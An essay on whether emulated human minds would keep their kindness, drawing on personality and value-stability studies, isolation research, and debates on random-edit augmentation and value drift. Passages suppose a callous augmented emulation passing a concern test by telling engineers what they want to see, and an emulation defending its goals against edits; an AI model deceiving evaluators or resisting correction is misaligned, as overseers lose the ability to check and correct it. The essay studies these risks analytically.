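Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits. Agreeableness, which includes warmth and empathy, is the closest to kindness. To track change, psychologists compare a group's average score at different ages. They also calculate rank-order stability, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the early scores don't help predict the later ones. A group could become kinder on average while its kindest members swapped places with its least kind, so anyone choosing people to emulate would need both measures.

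*Personality Stability and Change* (2022) combines many longitudinal studies. Rank-order stability, measured in 178,503 people, rises through childhood and levels off in young adulthood, at about 25. Average scores, measured in 242,542 people, move towards greater maturity.

The evidence on agreeableness is less consistent. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) pooled 92 samples and found that agreeableness changed only in old age. The British Psychological Society describes another combined analysis in which agreeableness rose in some studies and fell in others, so it looked flat overall. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used eight surveys that followed 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and estimates that agreeableness is 0.22 standard deviations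 higher at 90 than at 15. If agreeableness varies equally at both ages, the average 90-year-old is more agreeable than about 59% of 15-year-olds.

Even that may be too high, because older people tend to describe themselves in more flattering terms. Liisi Ausmees and her colleagues found in 2022 that age differences look smaller when acquaintances do the rating. The average person probably becomes slightly kinder with age, but the change takes most of a lifetime.

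Individuals change much more than the average does. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed 1,795 Americans for 50 years and found an average correlation of 0.31 between their early and late personality scores, after correcting for measurement error. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average at 16 would therefore score, on average, 0.31 standard deviations above it at 66. If the spread of scores stays the same, a correlation of r implies a typical distance of √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations between a person's two scores, which is about 1.2 here.

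Part of this change is just growing up. Studies that begin in adulthood mostly find more stability, though not always much more. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) cites correlations of 0.28 to 0.74 over 30 years in a group of middle-aged men, and of only 0.19 to 0.38 for three traits in Harvard graduates between ages 22 and 67.

Harris and colleagues traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14 on six characteristics, such as conscientiousness and perseverance. At 77, the Scots rated themselves, and someone who knew each of them well rated them too. None of the six characteristics showed a significant correlation across the 63 years, although a more complex analysis found some stability in one, steadiness of mood. Different people did the ratings at each age, which could account for some of the apparent change in character.

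### What people care about

Personality questionnaires mostly measure how people behave, while surveys of values measure what matters to them. A widely used scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz separates benevolence, or care for the people one knows, from universalism, or concern for everyone and for nature. The distinction matters because an emulation that lived among other emulations could remain very benevolent towards its friends while losing interest in ordinary people.

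Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation for benevolence was 0.57 after one year and 0.45 after twelve. For universalism it was 0.56 and 0.47. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation appears in the first year, which suggests that it comes largely from imprecise answers and passing moods, and that real change seems to be slower. Over the twelve years, the youngest adults came to value benevolence and universalism somewhat more, and power less.

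German data point the same way. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and 19,566 members of the general public over 26. In both groups, concern for others became more important with age, while success and power became less important. Studies this long are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most earlier studies either compared people of different ages at one time or followed the same people for at most three years.

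Some evidence also comes from behaviour. Erika Sparrow and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2021 and found that older adults behaved more altruistically than younger ones, by about 0.6 standard deviations. But the studies compared different people instead of following the same people as they aged, and the older adults may have been better able to afford to give.

### Predicting one's own future

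A laboratory that asked volunteers whether they expected to stay kind would have reason not to rely on their answers. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 adults, who were asked either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. This held for personality, values, and preferences such as favourite kind of music.

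People seem to remember accurately how much their personalities have changed, but to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a separate survey that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, on a scale where higher numbers mean less change. The equivalent figure was 0.51 when estimated from people's memories of their past selves and 0.65 when estimated from their predictions.

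Later work has complicated this. Harris and Busseri (2019) tested the illusion on 2,390 Americans' ratings of their life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) quote them in a reply as finding that most people were accurate or expected too much change. But satisfaction isn't a value, and people may find it easier to imagine being happier than caring about different things. The illusion may also be partly cultural. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants remembered more past change in their values than they expected in the future, but Chinese participants did not.

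The most worrying result for emulation comes from *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017). The researchers asked 155 American students to predict their own personality scores a year later, then measured their actual scores. About half the students improved overall, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, after predicting a gain of about 8. The rest declined by 12 points, after predicting a gain of almost 4.

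People seem worst at foreseeing changes in themselves that they wouldn't want. A volunteer's sincere promise that her emulation would never become callous would therefore be weak evidence, even over a single human decade.

### Two ways to reach the ten-thousandth year

An invented example shows how much depends on whether changes last. Suppose that concern for others shifts each year by a random amount, e, which is as likely to be up as down and has a typical size of 0.1 population standard deviations. Let d(t) be the distance from the starting level after t years. If the shifts simply accumulate, then

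d(t) = d(t − 1) + e(t)

and the typical distance is 0.1 × √t. It grows with the square root of time because some shifts cancel others. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation lives 10,000 subjective years in ten calendar years, and by then the typical distance is 0.1 × 100, or 10 standard deviations.

Now suppose that each year also pulls the trait 2% of the way back to where it started:

d(t) = 0.98 × d(t − 1) + e(t)

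After t years, the typical distance is 0.1 × √[(1 − 0.98²ᵗ) / (1 − 0.98²)]. As t grows, 0.98²ᵗ approaches zero and the distance levels off at 0.1 / √0.0396, or about 0.5.

| Subjective years | Typical distance if shifts accumulate | Typical distance with a 2% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.50 |

If a trait follows the usual bell curve, the most extreme of eight billion people is only about six standard deviations from the average. A mind that had moved by ten would be unlike anyone who has ever lived, and a scale made for humans might no longer measure it meaningfully. Drift of this kind is equally likely to make an emulation more or less caring. After 10,000 years, about 42% of emulations would be at least two standard deviations less caring than when they started, and another 42% would be at least that much more caring.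 With the 2% pull, only about three in 100,000 would have become that much less caring.

It is hard to tell these futures apart using human records. After ten years the two distances are almost the same. After 50 they differ noticeably, but only someone who already knew the size of the yearly shifts could identify the process. Accumulating yearly shifts of 0.066 would also produce a distance of 0.47 after 50 years, and 6.6 after 10,000. Measurements at several points in between would help, but questionnaires are imprecise, and many participants move away or die.

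A very weak pull would be even harder to detect. With a pull of 0.02% a year, the distance after 50 years would be 0.704 instead of 0.707, a difference no survey could pick up. After 10,000 years, the distance would be about 5 instead of 10.

*Personality over time* (2021), a review of old studies on the psychology blog Replication Index, estimates that personality correlates at 0.96 from one year to the next. If the rate of change is constant, the correlation would be about 0.65 after ten years, 0.13 after 50 and less than 0.02 after 100. This could happen without anyone leaving the human range, if people drift towards the population's average instead of back to their own starting points. An emulation of an unusually kind person that changed like this would lose almost all of that extra kindness after a subjective century, but it would be no more likely to be cruel than a person picked at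 random.

Other analyses find more lasting differences between people. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), about two-thirds of the differences among Germans in a long-running survey were lasting, and the rest faded quickly. If so, the correlation between early and late scores would never fall much below two-thirds. But Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) found that such a model couldn't explain 20 years of American data, because correlations were lower over 20 years than over ten, and the model implied they should be equally high. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, which combines 229 studies of 230,492 people, found that people differed more in how they had changed over longer intervals, which also counts against a strong pull back toward each person's lasting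 level.

There is also evidence that changes in personality don't accumulate endlessly. If everyone's changes simply added up, old people would differ from one another more than young people do. In 2016, René Mõttus and his colleagues compared adults of different ages and found little sign of this for most traits.

Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, offer a model that combines random events, the way people and their surroundings shape each other, and influences that stay constant throughout life. In a model like this, character is stable over the long run only if something constant keeps acting on it. For an emulation, it therefore matters whether that constant influence is in the brain or somewhere else.

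### Cut off from other people

A fast emulation that staff left alone over a weekend could go years without talking to anyone. The closest human experience is solitary confinement, which often makes people angry.

The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian interviewed 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts and reported in 1983 that nearly half fantasized about taking revenge on the guards, including torturing them. Most of the prisoners' symptoms faded soon after the isolation ended. They were suing over their conditions, which gave them a reason to stress the harm. The psychologist Craig Haney chose 100 men at random from an isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison in California. In his 2003 account, 88% reported irrational anger, 83% had withdrawn from other people and 61% had violent fantasies.

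Neither study had a comparison group. Maureen O'Keefe and her colleagues followed 247 Colorado prisoners for a year, some in isolation and some not, and found in 2010 that the isolated men did not generally get worse. Critics replied that some men in the comparison group had also spent time in isolation. Daniel Mears and William Bales matched Florida prisoners who had been in a high-security isolation unit with similar prisoners who had not. About 24% of the isolated group later committed another violent crime, compared with about 21% of the others. Because the difference is small, most of the violent fantasies are probably never acted on.

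These studies can't separate the effect of being alone from the effect of being locked up, because prisoners may also be angry with their captors. People who spend the winter at Antarctic stations are also cut off for months, but they volunteer, have company and know when they will leave. Many become irritable, low or sleepless. Lawrence Palinkas and his colleagues examined 313 of them in the 1990s and found that about 5% had developed a psychiatric disorder. Palinkas had earlier compared 327 American navy men who spent a winter there with 2,396 who had qualified to go but served elsewhere. The Antarctic group had fewer hospital admissions in later years, so the experience apparently did them no lasting harm.

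Having to stay can change this. In 1984 the doctor at an Argentine station burned it down after learning he would have to stay for the winter. He endangered his colleagues because he wanted to go home.

Isolated groups also tend to quarrel with the people outside. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and his colleagues found that the crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. Ordinary people could easily be in mission control's position, giving instructions to a close group of emulations that thought the people instructing it didn't understand its work.

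Two men who spent decades largely cut off from society treated the people near them very differently. Christopher Knight lived alone in the woods of Maine from 1986 to 2013 and spoke to almost nobody. He burgled nearby cabins about a thousand times for food and batteries, which frightened the owners, but he never attacked anyone. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda hid on a Philippine island for 29 years, until 1974, because he didn't believe that the Second World War had ended. He and the few comrades who were with him at first killed about 30 islanders. Onoda's loyalties had hardly drifted. He was dangerous because he kept acting on them after the war was over, and he stopped only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

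An emulation with outdated information could be dangerous for the same reason, especially if somebody restarted it from an old saved state. Otherwise, the human evidence suggests that isolation usually leads to distress and withdrawal, and that most people recover at least partly once it ends. Isolation produces hostility mainly when someone else imposes it. No prisoner or hermit has been alone for even one century, so we don't know whether a mind could recover from ten centuries of isolation.

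### Living a thousand times faster

An emulation with a perfect connection to the outside world could still lose touch with ordinary people because of its speed. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain and a friend took eight hours to answer its message, it would experience the wait as about eleven months.

The emulation could slow down to human speed whenever it had dinner with its sister, but during an hour's meal, colleagues still running at full speed would live through nearly six weeks. It might return to find that they had finished a project without it and were laughing at jokes it didn't understand. Even if it accepted this, ordinary people couldn't see it often enough. If it wanted to spend an hour with its sister once every subjective month, she would have only 43 minutes between visits and would spend more than half of every day and night with it.

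Friendships between ordinary people can fade after much shorter gaps. Sam Roberts and Robin Dunbar followed 30 students for 18 months as they left school. The students felt less close to friends when they had less contact, but their closeness to relatives changed little. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the emulation would still feel close to the sister, but most ordinary people would be strangers to it.

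This would remove the everyday occasions when people notice that someone needs help, though it wouldn't make an emulation want to hurt anyone. The emulated nurse might still feel for a patient she met, but she would meet very few, and her decisions could affect millions of people whose lives seemed almost motionless to her.

Emulations could keep one another company. Hardware that can run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed should be able to run ten at 100 times, so a laboratory that could afford one fast emulation could instead run a small group of slower ones. Human beings lived in small bands for most of their history, and a group of ten would be far better than solitude. The slower speed would also be closer to that of the people outside.

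This is a good way to keep emulations from going mad from loneliness, but it does much less to preserve their concern for ordinary people, since the crew in Moscow had company too. A group can also develop its own ideas about who matters. After the mutiny on the *Bounty*, nine mutineers settled on remote Pitcairn Island in 1790 with six Polynesian men and eleven women. The mutineers treated the Polynesian men as servants and took their partners. By the end of 1800 only one of the fifteen men was still alive, and most of the others had been killed because of the way the settlers treated one another. Yet isolation had not made the survivors and their children hostile to outsiders, and they welcomed an American ship when it arrived in 1808.

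### What keeps human character steady

Some of the stability in human character is inherited. In a 1993 twin study, Matt McGue and his colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 80% of what stayed the same in personality between the ages of about 20 and 30. An accurate emulation would start with everything those genes had built. But genes also keep affecting the adult brain by controlling which proteins its cells make. If modellers left that process out, an emulation might start with the original person's character but lack whatever normally restores it after a bad year.

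Ageing seems to contribute less to the stability of adult character than one might expect. *Personality Stability and Change* found little increase in stability after 25, whereas it should keep rising through middle age if ageing made people set in their ways. Stability also appears to fall in old age, largely because of failing health. An emulation that stayed biologically 40 for ever might therefore be about as steady as a 40-year-old, and would never develop dementia.

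An emulation might not mellow with age as people often do, though. The psychologist Laura Carstensen argues that people who sense that their time is short give priority to what is emotionally meaningful, such as the people they love. If that explains some of the warmth of later life, an emulation that expected to live for thousands of years would have less reason to develop it. The argument that people stay fond of their past selves is also based entirely on people who have had only one lifetime in which to change.

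Other people may do as much as the brain to keep character stable. A woman with a reputation for kindness attracts friends who expect it of her, and she may choose work, such as nursing, that rewards it. Fraley and Roberts include this kind of mutual influence in their model, and it could explain much of people's tendency to return to their usual character. An emulation could lose touch with these people within a few calendar weeks, though it would still remember them.

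New surroundings can also make people less agreeable. In 2012, Joshua Jackson and his colleagues reported that young German men who had done military service were less agreeable afterwards than those who had done civilian service, even after adjusting for initial differences. The gap was still there five years later, when the men had gone on to university or ordinary jobs. Their service had lasted less than a year, while an emulation could spend centuries working for one employer without ever returning to ordinary life.

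## Whether making an emulation more intelligent would change what it values

Augmentation would alter the emulation's program itself, whereas military service and solitude change people without anyone altering their brains. The first-minute argument doesn't rule out changes in values from such alterations.

Nick Bostrom nevertheless counts augmentation among the ways of giving a superintelligent mind good motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog's summary of part of his book, lists three others: writing the motives down as rules, restricting the mind to modest aims, and giving it a procedure for working out what to value. Augmentation instead starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent, so it works only if those motives survive the increase.

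### Improving a brain without understanding it

An engineer who can't explain how a brain thinks could still improve an emulation by trial and error. She would start 1,000 copies from a saved state and alter each at random, perhaps by strengthening some connections or changing how quickly a type of neuron recovers after firing. She would give every copy the same tests, keep the best one, delete the others, and make 1,000 new variants of the winner. This method, called an evolutionary algorithm, only requires a way to measure ability. It creates minds unlike any that were ever born, whereas market competition among unaltered emulations can only spread characters that some person already had.

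In August 2016 a LessWrong contributor argued that emulations could probably use this method on themselves to start an intelligence explosion, in which each improved mind is better at making further improvements. Robin Hanson is more doubtful because he thinks almost any random change to a brain would make it worse. One reply was that brains can tolerate large changes, since some people function well after surgeons remove an entire hemisphere. These cases don't show that random changes can improve a brain, but the method needs only one helpful variant in every thousand.

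Another participant asked why nobody would have done this earlier with a monkey's brain. If somebody did, the first highly intelligent emulation might never have had human values.

Cost could be a bigger obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and run at no more than about five times human speed. At its central estimate of $40,000 an hour, testing 20,000 variants for ten subjective hours each would cost $8 billion at human speed, or $1.6 billion at five times human speed. Until hardware became much cheaper, experimenters would have to use few variants and short tests, and a short test is more likely to measure puzzle-solving than kindness.

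Biologists have made mice that learn better than normal. In 1999 Joe Tsien and his colleagues increased the activity of a gene for a receptor involved in memory, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Two years later, another team reported that mice with this alteration also reacted more strongly to persistent pain. In 2015 Alexander McGirr and his colleagues described mice whose PDE4B enzyme was partly disabled, which learned quickly and were also less anxious. In both cases, changing a single gene affected the animals' feelings as well as their learning, though the studies didn't measure anything like concern for others.

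The 2026 memo points out that minor biochemical changes alter people's personalities, and that making somebody much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's post on Bostrom's book, made a similar point using the effects of brain injuries on character, and feared that extra abilities might destabilise whatever keeps a decent person's impulses under control.

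### Twenty rounds of selection

According to the 2016 post, selecting for intelligence would probably make an emulation's values drift, because nobody knows which features of a brain affect intelligence without affecting values. An invented example illustrates how much they might drift.

Suppose that edits change each variant's ability and its concern for others by separate random amounts, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. In each of 20 rounds, engineers make 1,000 variants and keep the most able. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so ability rises by about 20 × 3.24, or 65 units.

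If the effects on concern are unrelated to the effects on ability, the winner's change in concern is a single random draw, as likely to be up as down. Over 20 rounds, these changes typically add up to √20, or about 4.5 units, in either direction.

Suppose the two effects have a correlation of −0.1. A variant that is 3.24 units above average in ability will be, on average, 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.324 units below average in concern. Over 20 rounds, concern will fall by an average of 20 × 0.324, or about 6.5 units. Results will vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 4.5 units, so roughly 93% of emulations improved in this way would end up less caring than they began. An engineer who measured both traits in 100 variants would probably not notice a correlation this weak.

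| Rounds | Rise in ability | Typical wandering in concern | Average fall in concern if the correlation is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 65 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 324 | 10 | 32 |

These units measure the effects of edits, not differences between people. If one unit equals a tenth of a standard deviation in the human population, 20 rounds would make the emulation more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived and lower its concern by an average of 0.65 population standard deviations. An emulation of someone of average kindness would then be less caring than about three-quarters of people, which is well within the normal range. After 100 rounds, it would be less caring than 999 people in 1,000.

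The example assumes that the effects of edits add up. In a real brain they would interact, so a change that helped the original might harm a version that had been through ten rounds. The example also assumes that the correlation and the typical size of the effects stay the same, that the tests measure ability perfectly, and that the average edit leaves concern unchanged. That last assumption may be too optimistic, because most random changes to a brain do damage. If the average edit lowered concern by half a unit, 20 rounds would lower it by another ten units.

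The most important assumption is that nobody tests for concern. Suppose engineers shortlisted the ten most able variants in each round and kept the most caring of those ten. Even with the correlation of −0.1, concern would rise by about 25 units over 20 rounds, and ability would rise by about 53. But this requires an accurate measure of concern. If a clever, callous variant could pass the test by working out what the engineers wanted to see, the test would partly select for cleverness again.

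Nobody knows what the real correlation between ability and concern for people would be. It could be positive, since edits that do general damage would impair both, and the most able variants would be the least damaged. It could also depend on how engineers measured ability. The geneticist William Muir found something similar in hens, which often peck one another to death in crowded cages. He selected families by how well their members did when caged together, rather than selecting the best individual layers. In 1996 he reported that annual deaths had fallen from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, while egg production rose. Testing emulations in teams might likewise favour considerate variants, though they might be considerate only to their teammates.

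### Slower rounds and willing volunteers

The 2016 post also offers hope that, before it had lost too much concern, an improved emulation might become intelligent enough to work out how to keep improving without much further drift. The contributor therefore suggests long gaps between rounds, so that each version has time to work on the problem. In the example, an emulation that solved it after five rounds would have lost 1.6 units of concern on average instead of 6.5, although by then it might also care a little less about solving it.

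Experimenters could also stop once they had emulations somewhat more intelligent than any human, and ask them to design a safe AI instead. Either plan would fail if a less patient rival kept going. A commenter suggested selecting embryos for intelligence, so that the people whose brains were later scanned would already be more intelligent. This would produce far fewer broken minds, because embryos with the chosen genes would still grow up as people. Another participant agreed that this would be less risky but expected smaller gains.

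The first emulations to try random editing might be less cautious than most people. The early scans will probably destroy the brain and could easily fail, so they would attract people who tolerate high risks. Among those people's emulations, random editing would attract the ones who didn't mind what happened to their copies. Twenty rounds of 1,000 variants would create 20,000 altered minds, many of them psychologically broken, and anyone horrified by this would refuse. The contributor notes that emulation enthusiasts also tend to worry about AI safety, but expects the other effects to outweigh this.

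One commenter proposed starting with the frozen brains of people who had already died. Nobody would then have to volunteer to die for a scan, but the emulations would still have to agree to be edited, unless someone edited them without asking. Willingness to create broken copies is more worrying than willingness to die for a scan. Many people who risk their own lives are kind, but someone who can watch thousands of minds like their own break down may not be much troubled by a stranger's pain.

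### Partly corrupted values

In the 2016 post, the contributor thinks a superintelligence designed from scratch is overwhelmingly likely to lead to one of two outcomes. If its designers get its goals right, the result is the best achievable future, and if they don't, everybody dies. An augmented emulation would start with human values and might lose only some of them, so it could create a future much worse than the best one but much better than extinction. But human brains are also capable of malice, so the contributor thinks augmentation is slightly more likely than designed AI to lead to something worse than extinction.

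One commenter thought outcomes worse than extinction were much more likely than extinction itself, and could hardly imagine intermediate outcomes. Like those who think value is fragile, they doubted that a slight change in goals would change the outcome only slightly. They expected selection to produce a mind that still wanted people around and kept some sadism or desire for power, but had no compassion.

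The reply was that giving a goal less weight does much less harm than losing it, which is like Katja Grace's objection to the fragility of value. A very powerful mind might even have enough resources to satisfy all its desires almost completely. The commenter called this idea "kind of ludicrous" when applied to empathy and sadism, and the response was that most pairs of goals aren't directly opposed.

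That is true of most pairs, but the commenter chose the pair that matters most to a potential victim. Compassion restrains whatever cruelty an ordinary person has, so an edit that weakened compassion could make an emulation behave more cruelly without adding any cruelty. Still, random edits should be about as likely to weaken cruelty as compassion, unless the tests of ability happened to reward cruelty. Indifference seems a more likely result than crueller behaviour, which would require the emulation's existing cruelty to survive as well as its compassion to weaken.

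### Preserving values that nobody understands

In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that no method of augmentation would preserve an emulation's values until somebody had a good theory of what values are. People can't keep values constant without knowing what they consist of, and their rules of thumb about values may fail for unfamiliar kinds of minds. The participant expected augmentation either to improve the emulation very little or to keep changing its values. The drift might stop once the emulation was intelligent enough to work out how to preserve its values, but by then they would no longer be human.

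Surgeons sometimes preserve abilities that nobody fully understands. When they remove a tumour near the brain's language areas, they often keep the patient awake and talking, and if stimulating a spot interrupts her speech, they don't cut there. They can do this without a theory of language because they notice mistakes within seconds. An engineer would have no equally quick way to check whether an emulation still cared about strangers. According to the 2026 memo, the effects of changes would probably also be harder to interpret in an emulation than in an AI with a design that engineers control.

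Another participant in the earlier discussion replied that people want the values they would have if they were more intelligent and had longer to think, rather than exactly the values they have now. The simplest way to find those values, the participant argued, is to make people more intelligent and see what they come to care about. A large and varied group could correct members who went badly wrong. Human values have also changed over the centuries, and the participant didn't think anyone regarded that as bad.

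The first participant answered that nothing would bring the values back once they had shifted. A mind with slightly different values has no reason to restore its predecessor's, so small losses add up even if every step looks harmless.

Much depends on whether augmentation gives an emulation better reasons or directly alters what it cares about. A man who stops eating octopus after learning how intelligent octopuses are has changed his mind in a way his earlier self might accept, given the same information. If an edit makes an emulation care less about suffering, its earlier self has no such reason to agree. Greater intelligence might lead to many changes like the man's, but random editing acts directly on whatever makes the emulation care, and could easily reduce its concern for suffering at the same time. Observers would see only that its opinions had changed, and it might give excellent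 arguments for the new ones in either case.

### Unfriendly values or unpredictable ones

In the 2013 exchange that began with Wei Dai's defence of accurate copies, one participant expected a doubling of intelligence to change values and a tenfold increase to make them incomprehensible. The sceptic agreed that they would be incomprehensible, but was fairly certain that they would not include altruism towards humanity.

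The other participant thought the sceptic was claiming to know too much. If augmented minds' values were incomprehensible, nobody could say what those values left out. The minds might stop caring about ordinary people, or care about them more than anything else. They might care about insects, crystals or empty space. They might value nothing, including their own existence, and switch themselves off.

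The sceptic replied that a mind could value almost infinitely many things, so the chance that it would value ordinary people was tiny. The other participant agreed, provided that the mind's new values had nothing to do with its old ones.

That condition is doubtful if augmentation happens gradually. Suppose concern varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and each of 20 rounds of editing shifts an emulation's concern by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Concern before and after would still correlate at 1/√1.2, or about 0.91, so the kindest originals would mostly produce the kindest augmented emulations. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the correlation would be only 1/√21, or about 0.22. The sceptic's reasoning therefore applies better to drastic changes than to small ones. The other participant also thought that some improvements, such as a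 larger short-term memory, might leave values unchanged, but doubted that human values and intelligence could be separated cleanly in general.

Unpredictable values could be almost as bad for ordinary people as unfriendly ones. An emulation that came to care only about crystals would be as indifferent to people as one that had lost only its altruism.

### How intelligent people treat others

The sceptic suggested studying geniuses and extrapolating from them. The evidence gives little support to the idea that intelligence makes people callous. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and his colleagues combined the results of 272 studies and found almost no correlation between intelligence and agreeableness. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and his colleagues analysed 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or a manipulative personality.

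Some studies of behaviour and attitudes are more encouraging. Ian Deary and his colleagues followed 7,070 British people born in 1970 and found that those who did well on intelligence tests at ten tended to be less racist and more supportive of working women at 30. The finding is relevant to emulations because it concerns attitudes towards people unlike oneself, though more intelligent children may also learn which answers sound respectable.

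Crime also tends to fall as intelligence rises. Joseph Schwartz and his colleagues found this in 2015 among Finnish men born in 1987, with signs of a different pattern at the top and bottom of the range. However, official records miss criminals who are clever enough not to get caught. When James Oleson surveyed 465 people with exceptionally high IQs, they admitted to slightly more offences than a comparison group. But people who volunteer to describe their secret crimes may not be typical.

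Economists study cooperation using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared repeated games played at different American universities. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

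Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted players into groups by intelligence. Cooperation began at similar rates, then rose to nearly 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. But when the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that cooperation was less likely to benefit the players, the difference disappeared. The more intelligent players were apparently better at seeing when cooperation was in their interest. An augmented emulation might see just as clearly that it had nothing to gain from cooperating with ordinary people.

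These studies all compare different people, so they don't show what would happen to one person whose intelligence rose sharply. Still, people differ in intelligence partly because of thousands of small genetic differences, which are somewhat like random edits. If the differences that raise intelligence also made people much less caring, intelligence and agreeableness should be clearly negatively correlated. They aren't, which is mildly reassuring and suggests that the 4.5 units of wandering in the example may be more realistic than the fall of 6.5. But natural selection has had many generations to remove genetic variants that left people unable to live with others, and nothing would have filtered an engineer's edits that way.

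### Whether a mind would protect its values

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system with goals would normally try to keep them, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. A kind emulation would therefore refuse an edit that it expected to make it callous. Sotala lists the ability to change their own motivations among the advantages of digital minds, so a kind emulation might strengthen its concern for others before taking on new abilities.

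This argument works best for edits whose effects the emulation can foresee. Under random selection, the starting emulation can refuse to take part, but each variant wakes up with its values already altered, and those are the values it will defend if it defends any. One commenter on the 2016 post also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality. An emulation could become much better at solving problems without becoming reflective enough to notice that its aims had changed.

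Even an emulation that foresaw the risks might accept them for good reasons. Suppose the emulated nurse can double the number of patients she saves by accepting an edit that has a 1% chance of destroying her concern for them. If an uncaring version would only stop helping, she can expect to save 1.98 times as many patients by accepting, and the same reasoning applies to each later edit. After 20 such edits she would be about a million times as capable, with an 18% chance of no longer caring about anyone. If an uncaring version might harm people, she should refuse much sooner, but she would have to recognise that danger while she still cared.

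People also don't guard their values as carefully as Omohundro's argument predicts. They have children, join armies and convert to new religions, knowing that these choices may change what they care about, and hardly any arrange beforehand for someone to change them back.

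## What could keep an emulation's character within humane bounds

Writers on emulation have proposed several safeguards, each of which blocks only some routes to hostility. For example, a person about to be scanned could arrange for someone to change her emulation back if its values drifted, using a state saved on its first day, which would preserve the values she started with.

### Choosing the first people to emulate

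Screening volunteers guards against emulating people who are already dangerous. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a search in three stages. First, the organisers would advertise as widely as they could and reject anyone under 21, over 65 or with a past brain injury. The remaining applicants would then take personality tests long and tedious enough to put off anyone who wasn't serious. Finally, the finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as funding allowed, so that the researchers could see how they normally behave and the finalists could change their minds.

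Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with convictions for violence, diagnoses such as antisocial personality disorder or bipolar disorder, or close ties to the research team. They want someone compassionate who dislikes conflict and cares little about power. They also want someone who values achievement and excitement, because such people tend to be happier. But in the Schwartz scheme of values they use, achievement lies next to power and opposite concern for others, so few people put both achievement and concern for others first. A project whose main goal is safety should drop achievement from the list.

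Even imperfect tests for psychopathy could help a lot. Suppose 3% of applicants are psychopaths, and the tests reject 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. The chance that a group of ten accepted applicants includes at least one psychopath falls from 26% to about 3%. If psychopaths fake their answers so well that the tests reject only half of them, the chance is about 16%.

People volunteering to be the first person emulated would have a strong reason to fake altruism, because whoever was chosen would gain a kind of immortality. Feygin and colleagues treat the Human Genome Project as a precedent, but its DNA donors gained nothing personally, so altruism was almost their only reason to volunteer.

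The other precedents are astronauts, judges and secretaries-general of the United Nations. NASA could test its early astronauts on something close to the job, because they were already experienced pilots, but selectors cannot test a candidate on life as an emulation. Vetting also sometimes fails. In 2007 an astronaut who had passed NASA's screening attacked a romantic rival with pepper spray. The UN looks for moral authority in its secretary-general, yet Kurt Waldheim held the post from 1972 to 1981 while concealing his wartime service with German forces that committed atrocities in the Balkans. Neither had unchecked power, but an emulation might, and its selectors would have no record of how the candidate had used such power.

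Another objection is that carefully selected people would be unrepresentative. Selectors tend to favour people like themselves, and they might exclude people with bipolar disorder, most of whom are no danger to anyone. Feygin and colleagues want candidates from many cultures, though they expect a much less diverse group to run the project. One compromise is to borrow from jury selection, in which courts summon people at random and then remove those who are clearly unsuitable. An emulation project could screen out dangerous applicants and draw lots among the rest, which would require agreement only about who is dangerous, not about who is best.

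### Starting with many people

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate a team of AI safety researchers all at once, so that one rogue emulation would face several others. This protects against a bad choice or a single faulty copy, but less well against faults the whole team shares, such as a scanning error or a professional blind spot.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Laboratories might have hundreds of scans in storage by the time somebody worked out how to run one. But engineers who didn't understand the brain would find it harder to notice a fault in a copy.

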